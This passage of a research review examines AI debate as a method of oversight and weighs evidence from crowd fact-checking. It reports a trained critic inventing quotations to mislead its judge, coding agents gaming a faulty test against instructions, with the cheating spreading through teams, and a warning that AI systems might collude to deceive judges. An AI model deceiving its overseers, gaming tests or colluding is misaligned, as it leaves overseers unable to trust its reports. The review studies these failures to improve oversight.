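Debate clearly helped in the first three pairings, mostly because judges approved fewer wrong answers. The size of the gains depended partly on how the prompt was worded, since a simpler prompt reduced the first gain to 7.3 points. The last two gains could easily be due to chance. In those pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked less after seeing the critic's statements. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic knows more than the judge and the judge treats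 the critic's statements as claims to verify, though with only five pairings this remains a hypothesis.

In another condition, the judge saw only the proposed answer and the critic's opening speech. In the three pairings where debate helped, the verdicts matched those from full debates 94–99% of the time. A single objection therefore helped the judge about as much as a full exchange, and it took less work to produce.

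Kenton and colleagues also found no benefit from a rebuttal with their standard judge. They then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. With this weaker judge, debate worked better with a rebuttal than without one, and both worked better than having no critic. The solver became nearly as accurate as it had been under the standard judge with a critic and no rebuttal.

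A weak judge can't be the whole explanation, because rebuttals didn't help Elasky and colleagues' weakest judges. Training may also matter, because Elasky and colleagues didn't train their critics to win, and those critics mostly erred by approving wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues did train their critic, and when the judge was weakened, it learned to invent quotations and falsely claim that the solver had misread the problem. Without a rebuttal, the solver couldn't point out that a quotation was invented. Rebuttals may therefore help little against an honest critic but much more against a dishonest one, though neither study tests this directly.

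In Michael and colleagues' debates between humans, about six of the 24 wrong verdicts came after a single round, before either debater could answer the other. Another round might have corrected some of them, but the judges may also have stopped early in many debates that they got right.

### Advisers who try to agree

Debate gives each side a reason to defend its answer even when that answer is wrong. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with a cooperative alternative on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions. Two AI models had given different answers to each question, one of them correct. In debate, each model defended its original answer for five turns. In the cooperative version, the models looked for the point on which their disagreement depended, and either could adopt the other's answer. The discussion ended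 when they agreed, or after five turns.

The judges were much weaker models that answered 19.6% of the questions correctly on their own. They were right 49.2% of the time after a debate and 62.1% after a cooperative discussion. Cooperative discussion did better in 10 of the 12 combinations of judge, advisers and question set, and in eight of those the difference was too large to attribute to chance.

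Picking between the two advisers' answers at random would have been right half the time, so debate did not help these judges choose. They did better, at 57.0%, when they read each adviser's arguments separately, with no exchange. Always accepting the stronger model's answer in each pair would have scored 64.6%, higher than any of these methods. A real overseer might not know which model to trust, but could learn this from questions with known answers.

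The judge had little effect on the outcome in the cooperative version. The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases, and one judge, GPT-4o-mini, adopted their shared answer in 605 of 607. Since judges were wrong 38% of the time, roughly a third of the discussions must have ended with both advisers agreeing on a wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap. It is also a form of silence as concession, because nobody objects once the adviser with the right answer gives up.

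Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are honest and suggest that a dishonest one would harm both methods about equally. They didn't test this, and cooperation could well be more vulnerable. A dishonest adviser that persuades its partner removes the only objection the judge would have heard, whereas a debate requires the other adviser to keep objecting.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of opposing roles either. In the cooperative version, the advisers had a different goal, could switch sides and were asked to find the central disagreement, and the discussion could end early. With stronger judges, debate did about three points better. The models also weren't trained for either method, whereas the main benefit in Kenton and colleagues' experiment emerged during training.

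### Judges with an answer already in mind

Michael and colleagues' judges began 91% of the debates with almost no opinion, giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. By contrast, a person overseeing a capable AI system would often know which answer the system had given and expect it to be right.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied judges in that position in *Confirmation bias*. They asked 192 people questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, and let them talk to an AI model that was right three times out of four. Half the participants first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers. Participants were right about 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted the model's answer.

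Participants who read both arguments gave correct final answers 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, which was not a significant difference overall. Reading both did help when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that analysis. The experiment was much simpler than a debate because the two arguments did not respond to each other.

In a second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions after seeing GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time. They then spent about 20 minutes per question on online research. Half also received an AI-generated list of things to check, but it didn't help. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. Ten people who did the research with no AI help were also right 73% of the time.

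Participants in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing the research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Misleading sources may also have contributed, because when a question misleads an AI model, the easiest sources to find may be wrong. A protocol could reduce the problem by not telling the judge which answer the AI system prefers, but the judge might guess it.

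AI judges can also be hard to persuade. In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whether or not that verdict favoured the solver. The critic improved only slowly. The same model readily learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when its reward depended on its own verdict, so its main difficulty as a critic seems to have been convincing the judge.

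Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested AI judges on choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research, a task that lacks the definite answers of mathematics. Their benchmark, TASTE, has 92 pairs of proposals. Experienced researchers labelled the pairs, discussing their disagreements and revising their scores, and the benchmark includes only labels in which they reported strong confidence. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

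With 92 pairs, sampling error alone means the model's true rate of agreement with the experts could be from about 50% to 70%, so it may have done little better than guessing. The labels also record only what experts preferred, and nobody knows which proposals would have produced better research. The models judged without a debate. Researchers could add a critic for each proposal to see whether the models agree with the experts more often, but the critics might only make the choice harder if the judge can't tell a serious objection from a trivial one.

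### Which rules researchers have varied

These experiments compare different speakers and different numbers of turns much more carefully than they compare rules about burdens and silence.

| Design choice | Did researchers vary it separately? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a critic or opponent | Mostly, though Kenton and colleagues also changed the learning rate | Helped with human experts and in three of five AI pairings; reduced reward hacking |
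| Allowing a rebuttal | Yes | Helped only a weakened judge facing a trained critic |
| Limiting the critique's length | Partly, since the trials without a limit were preliminary | Without a limit, the critic dominated |
| Cooperation in place of opposition | No, several rules changed together | Cooperation did better with weak judges |
| Showing people arguments for both answers | Yes | No clear overall gain, but fewer errors when the AI was wrong |
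| Requiring proof of advanced results | No | Unknown |
| Treating unanswered arguments as conceded | No | Unknown |
| Allowing a draw | Only in preliminary trials | No benefit over training without a critic |

Researchers could test the concession rule on existing debates. They would mark the claims that the opponent never answered, check which were true, and give the same transcripts to two groups of judges. One group would treat the unanswered claims as conceded, and the other would treat them as unproved. This would show how the rule affects verdicts on those debates. To see how debaters adapt to the rule, the researchers would also have to train them under each version, since counting unanswered claims as conceded could reward a debater for making more claims than its opponent can answer.

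## Does evidence from crowds carry over to AI debate?

Most of the evidence about burdens of proof and silence comes from crowds, and experiments with AI debate have barely tested either. Whether designers of debate can borrow from crowds depends on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. In both settings, judges with limited knowledge or time rule on claims made by people or systems that know more.
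2. In crowds, the rulings depend on who has the burden of proof, what silence counts for and who reviews.
3. These rules work through causes that are also present in debate.
4. Findings about the rules should therefore guide the design of debate.

Others have already proposed using research on people to improve AI oversight. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* called for psychologists, economists and political scientists to study the human side of alignment. In *Cognitive Science*, part of its research agenda, the UK's AI Security Institute looks for ways to reduce the systematic errors that human judges introduce into training.

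### Formulas carry over better than figures

The judges on crowd platforms and in AI debate are only loosely alike. A Community Notes rater who skips a difficult claim could often settle it with an afternoon's work, while a person overseeing an AI system might never be able to settle the claims they have to judge, however long they worked.

Rules affect rulings almost by definition, since more notes appear if X lowers its threshold for showing them. There is much less evidence that rules affect how often rulings are correct. Researchers have replayed Community Notes ratings under other rules and counted unresolved Wikipedia disputes, but they seldom checked whether the rulings were correct.

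Crowds and AI debates seem to make mistakes for the same reasons. People in crowds have limited attention, copy one another and speak up mainly when they have a reason to. Similarly, debaters have word limits, AI judges often learn from similar data, and a critic objects more when objections earn a reward. But a shared cause can be much stronger in one setting than in the other. The formula for the value of silence applies wherever somebody can object to a claim, but catch rates measured in crowds may not carry over to AI. Wikipedia editors removed 42% of planted falsehoods within 48 hours, and an AI critic might catch far more or far fewer.

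Designers can therefore reuse the formulas, but they have to measure the values in them again. Whether they can reuse anything else depends on how seriously they take the differences between crowds and debate.

### An opponent in every debate

A debate always has an opponent, while a false sentence on Wikipedia may have no readers who care. This difference is a good reason to ignore the evidence about unread sentences, but a weaker reason to ignore cases in which somebody looked and missed the error, such as the hoaxes that patrollers approved.

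An assigned opponent can miss errors too, as some of Elasky and colleagues' critics did. The opponent may also see an error but fail to convince the judge of it. Irving and colleagues worried about a debater who opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, because the rebuttal may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Finally, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) warns that advanced AI systems might work together to deceive the judge instead of opposing each other.

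### Debaters trained to win

Volunteers have mixed motives, but many want the article or note to be right. Training rewards a debater only for winning. Hoaxers, organised groups of raters and oracle voters who have bet on the result are therefore better models for a dishonest debater than the average volunteer is, because they also gain from a false ruling.

The usual reply is that the other debater is also trying to win. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) provides some support for this, although its models were much weaker than current ones. Michael and colleagues acknowledged that their human debaters may not have found the best dishonest strategies, which would have made debate look safer than it is.

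Some debate tactics sway people regardless of the truth. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories. They rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, length, logical fallacies or a misleading first impression. This moved verdicts about 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric probably has a smaller effect. But training AI debaters would similarly favour whatever sways the judge.

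### Looking things up

Crowd judges can usually check sources, and doing so helped the paid panels that rated news articles. But a debate judge may see only what the debaters quote, so accuracy figures from crowds could overstate how accurate that judge would be.

However, not all debates hide the evidence, and a designer could let the judge search. Searching also helps less when the judge can't evaluate the results. The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers became more confident even in the wrong ones. This objection weakens the accuracy figures more than it weakens the rule that whoever makes a claim must supply a source. That rule may matter even more when the judge can't look for one.

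### When the judge is far behind

One Wikipedia editor may know much more than another about a subject such as brass bands, but a future AI system could be more capable than its judge at almost everything. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* compared four oversight games and found that, for a given gap in skill, oversight was most likely to succeed in debate. But success became less likely in all four games as the supervised system got further ahead.

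Findings may not even carry over from human judges to AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific developments, such as mirror-image molecules. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. When they heard from a single adviser, their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Of five leading AI models that judged without instructions about what to believe, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that could be chance.

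The contrast is less clear than the title suggests. The human debate judges started below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, so guessing again could account for some of their gain. The AI judges already answered most questions correctly, so they had less room to improve. Still, designers shouldn't assume that a rule that helped people will also help an AI judge.

A procedure can work despite a large gap in ability between the judge and the AI if the judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an AI system that claims a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the organiser checks one of the schedule's *J* requirements at random, a schedule with a conflict fails the check with probability at least 1/*J*, however clever the system is. The organiser only needs to compare a few entries correctly. Many important claims don't divide into such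 simple checks, so the gap in ability remains the most serious objection.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

Adding a hundred AI judges costs far less than adding a hundred people, but the extra AI judges may add almost no information. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within juries made of copies of the same Qwen3 model. By the formula for the effective number of reviewers, copies with a correlation of 0.95 are together worth at most about 1.05 independent judges, however many there are.

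AI models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes, so combining their judgments helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested AI judges on choosing the better of two responses. Ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, counted as about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as only 1.4 independent judges. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

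Shared mistakes matter most in training. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) predicts that a judge's random errors will average out over many debates, and treats only systematic ones as a concern. Adding judges who make the same systematic error does not correct it.

Bad behaviour can also spread among AI agents that usually behave well on their own. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Most agents had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. Their instructions prohibited writing code that gamed the test. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code, in which code that passed the tests was marked as accepted. Of those who saw that a teammate's cheating code had been accepted,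 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

A third of team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Rejecting a cheat didn't reliably stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw a reviewed cheat then cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

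Objections worked best when they came early. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no labels, but 82% did if the record already labeled the cheat as accepted. On Wikipedia, too, a claim can become harder to challenge once others have relied on it.

These agents were writing code, not judging debates. Most of the experiments used a single model, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where a teammate's cheat had been accepted. So it is an inference that a false argument could spread the same way if debaters or judges could read earlier debates where it had won.

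Giving each judge a fresh start might prevent this. Within one conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

Copies of an AI model share errors, which is a good reason not to expect a crowd's benefits from a panel of AI judges. Evidence from crowds already shows that many votes may contain little independent evidence, and shared errors make that warning more relevant to AI debate.

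### Testing against outcomes

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has suggested looking for lessons about oversight in how people make scientific and philosophical progress, since societies have repeatedly discovered new truths. But Hubinger is sceptical of rewarding people or models for satisfying a judge, as both peer review and debate do. In several scientific fields, that approach encouraged striking results that other teams could not replicate. Hubinger emphasises outcomes more, such as whether an experiment turns out as an idea predicts, along with markets, which can reward a good idea before the outcome is known.

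The same criticism applies to much of the evidence from crowds, which shows only what satisfied raters or voters. Many questions people would want AI debate to answer also have no outcome that anyone can check in time. Researchers can still test a debate protocol on questions with known answers before anyone relies on it for questions without them.

The following proposals would do that. They are inferences from the evidence on crowds and debate, except where a named source suggests the same thing.

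### Plant errors to measure a critic's silence

A judge can't tell what a critic's silence means without knowing how often the critic misses false claims. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that human checks count as evidence only if they have a known chance of exposing a false claim. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing in advance whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge does. Planting errors in arguments would extend this test to individual steps.

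Researchers could take 1,000 long arguments they know are sound, such as computer-checked proofs written out in words, and put a false step in half of them. The critic would read them under its usual word limit. Suppose it challenges 80% of the false steps and 5% of the true ones. When the critic doesn't challenge a step, the odds that the step is true then rise by a factor of 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. In ordinary arguments where one step in ten is false, we should expect about 2.3% of the unchallenged steps to be false.

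The researchers would then check that prediction against errors the debaters had made themselves. If the critic caught only 30% of those, about 7.6% of the unchallenged steps would be false, more than three times the prediction. That would count against the proposal, because planted errors would then be a poor guide to natural ones. The researchers would also have to repeat the test after training, which can change how often a critic objects.

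Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, describe a way to detect some of the errors that models share when nobody knows the correct answers. For example, they ask two models separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both statements, they share an error, because the statements can't both be true. The method gives only a minimum for shared error, because it misses cases in which both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

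### Let the judge answer "not established"

A judge who must pick a winner has to rule even when neither side has made its case. A third answer, "not established", would let the judge say so, and researchers could then report coverage as well as precision. Zhang and colleagues already make rejection the default when time runs out.

In Carro and colleagues' study, human judges were right in 61.3% of their rulings after a debate. Keeping only rulings with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised accuracy to 75.0%, but left just 27.6% of the rulings. At these rates, a designer who applied this filter to 1,000 questions would reduce wrong rulings from 387 to 69, but also right ones from 613 to 207.

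The side with the burden of proof should get no reward for this answer, because equal rewards would give neither debater a reason to be honest. The critic could get a small reward, but less than for exposing a real error, so that it has more reason to look for errors than to spread doubt.

To test this, researchers could train one group of debaters with a judge who must choose and another with a judge who has the third option, then compare them on new questions with known answers. If the judge who must choose also gave a confidence level for each ruling, the researchers could discard the least confident rulings until both judges had the same coverage. If precision was then equal, the third option would have added nothing. The proposal would also look weaker if debaters learned to make only safe claims and coverage fell sharply on the hard questions.

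Simulations by Zhang and colleagues give some reason to expect a disappointing result. One AI model questioned another about its answers. The answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

### Require agreement between judges who err differently

Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a majority of several randomly chosen judges might be better than one judge. A stricter approach, based on the bridging rule on Community Notes, would be to accept a ruling only when judges who usually make different mistakes agree. To identify such judges, a designer could group AI judges by their mistakes on questions with known answers.

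The benefit depends on how accurate the judges are as well as how different. If two judges err with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, Gorbett and colleagues' formula gives the chance that both are wrong:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The table applies this to questions with two possible answers. The first two rows use average figures from Hossain and colleagues, and the last row is hypothetical.

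| Judges who must agree | Accuracy of each | Error correlation | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two leading models | 92%, 92% | 0.56 | 94% | 95% |
| A leading model and a small open one | 92%, 66% | 0.07 | 65% | 94% |
| Two leading models with nearly unrelated errors | 92%, 92% | 0.07 | 86% | 99% |

Replacing one strong judge with a weak but more independent one loses a lot of coverage and gains no precision. A strong judge with different errors would help a great deal, but such judges seem hard to find. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families barely changed how often both accepted a false claim. The rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9% in one test and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% in another.

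Hossain and colleagues tested a rule similar to bridging. It favours decisions that have support from outside a group of judges known to share a weakness. The rule improved precision by 2 to 5 points when the researchers had added errors based on that weakness to the data. On eight sets of fact-checking questions without these added errors, it did no better than a simple majority vote.

A fair experiment would first use one set of questions to choose two pairs of equally accurate judges, one pair that makes similar errors and one that makes different errors. On new questions, the researchers would compare how many false claims each pair accepted at the same coverage. If the numbers were equal, the proposal would have failed. The pair with different errors should also beat the best single judge with its least confident rulings removed. That may be difficult, since the best three-judge panel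 in *SLMJury* (2026) was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best judge alone.

The judges should decide separately. When Carro and colleagues had three copies of one model discuss a debate until they agreed, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Researchers would also need to repeat the comparison after training debaters against each pair of judges, because a debater trained to convince both judges may learn to exploit the mistakes they still share.
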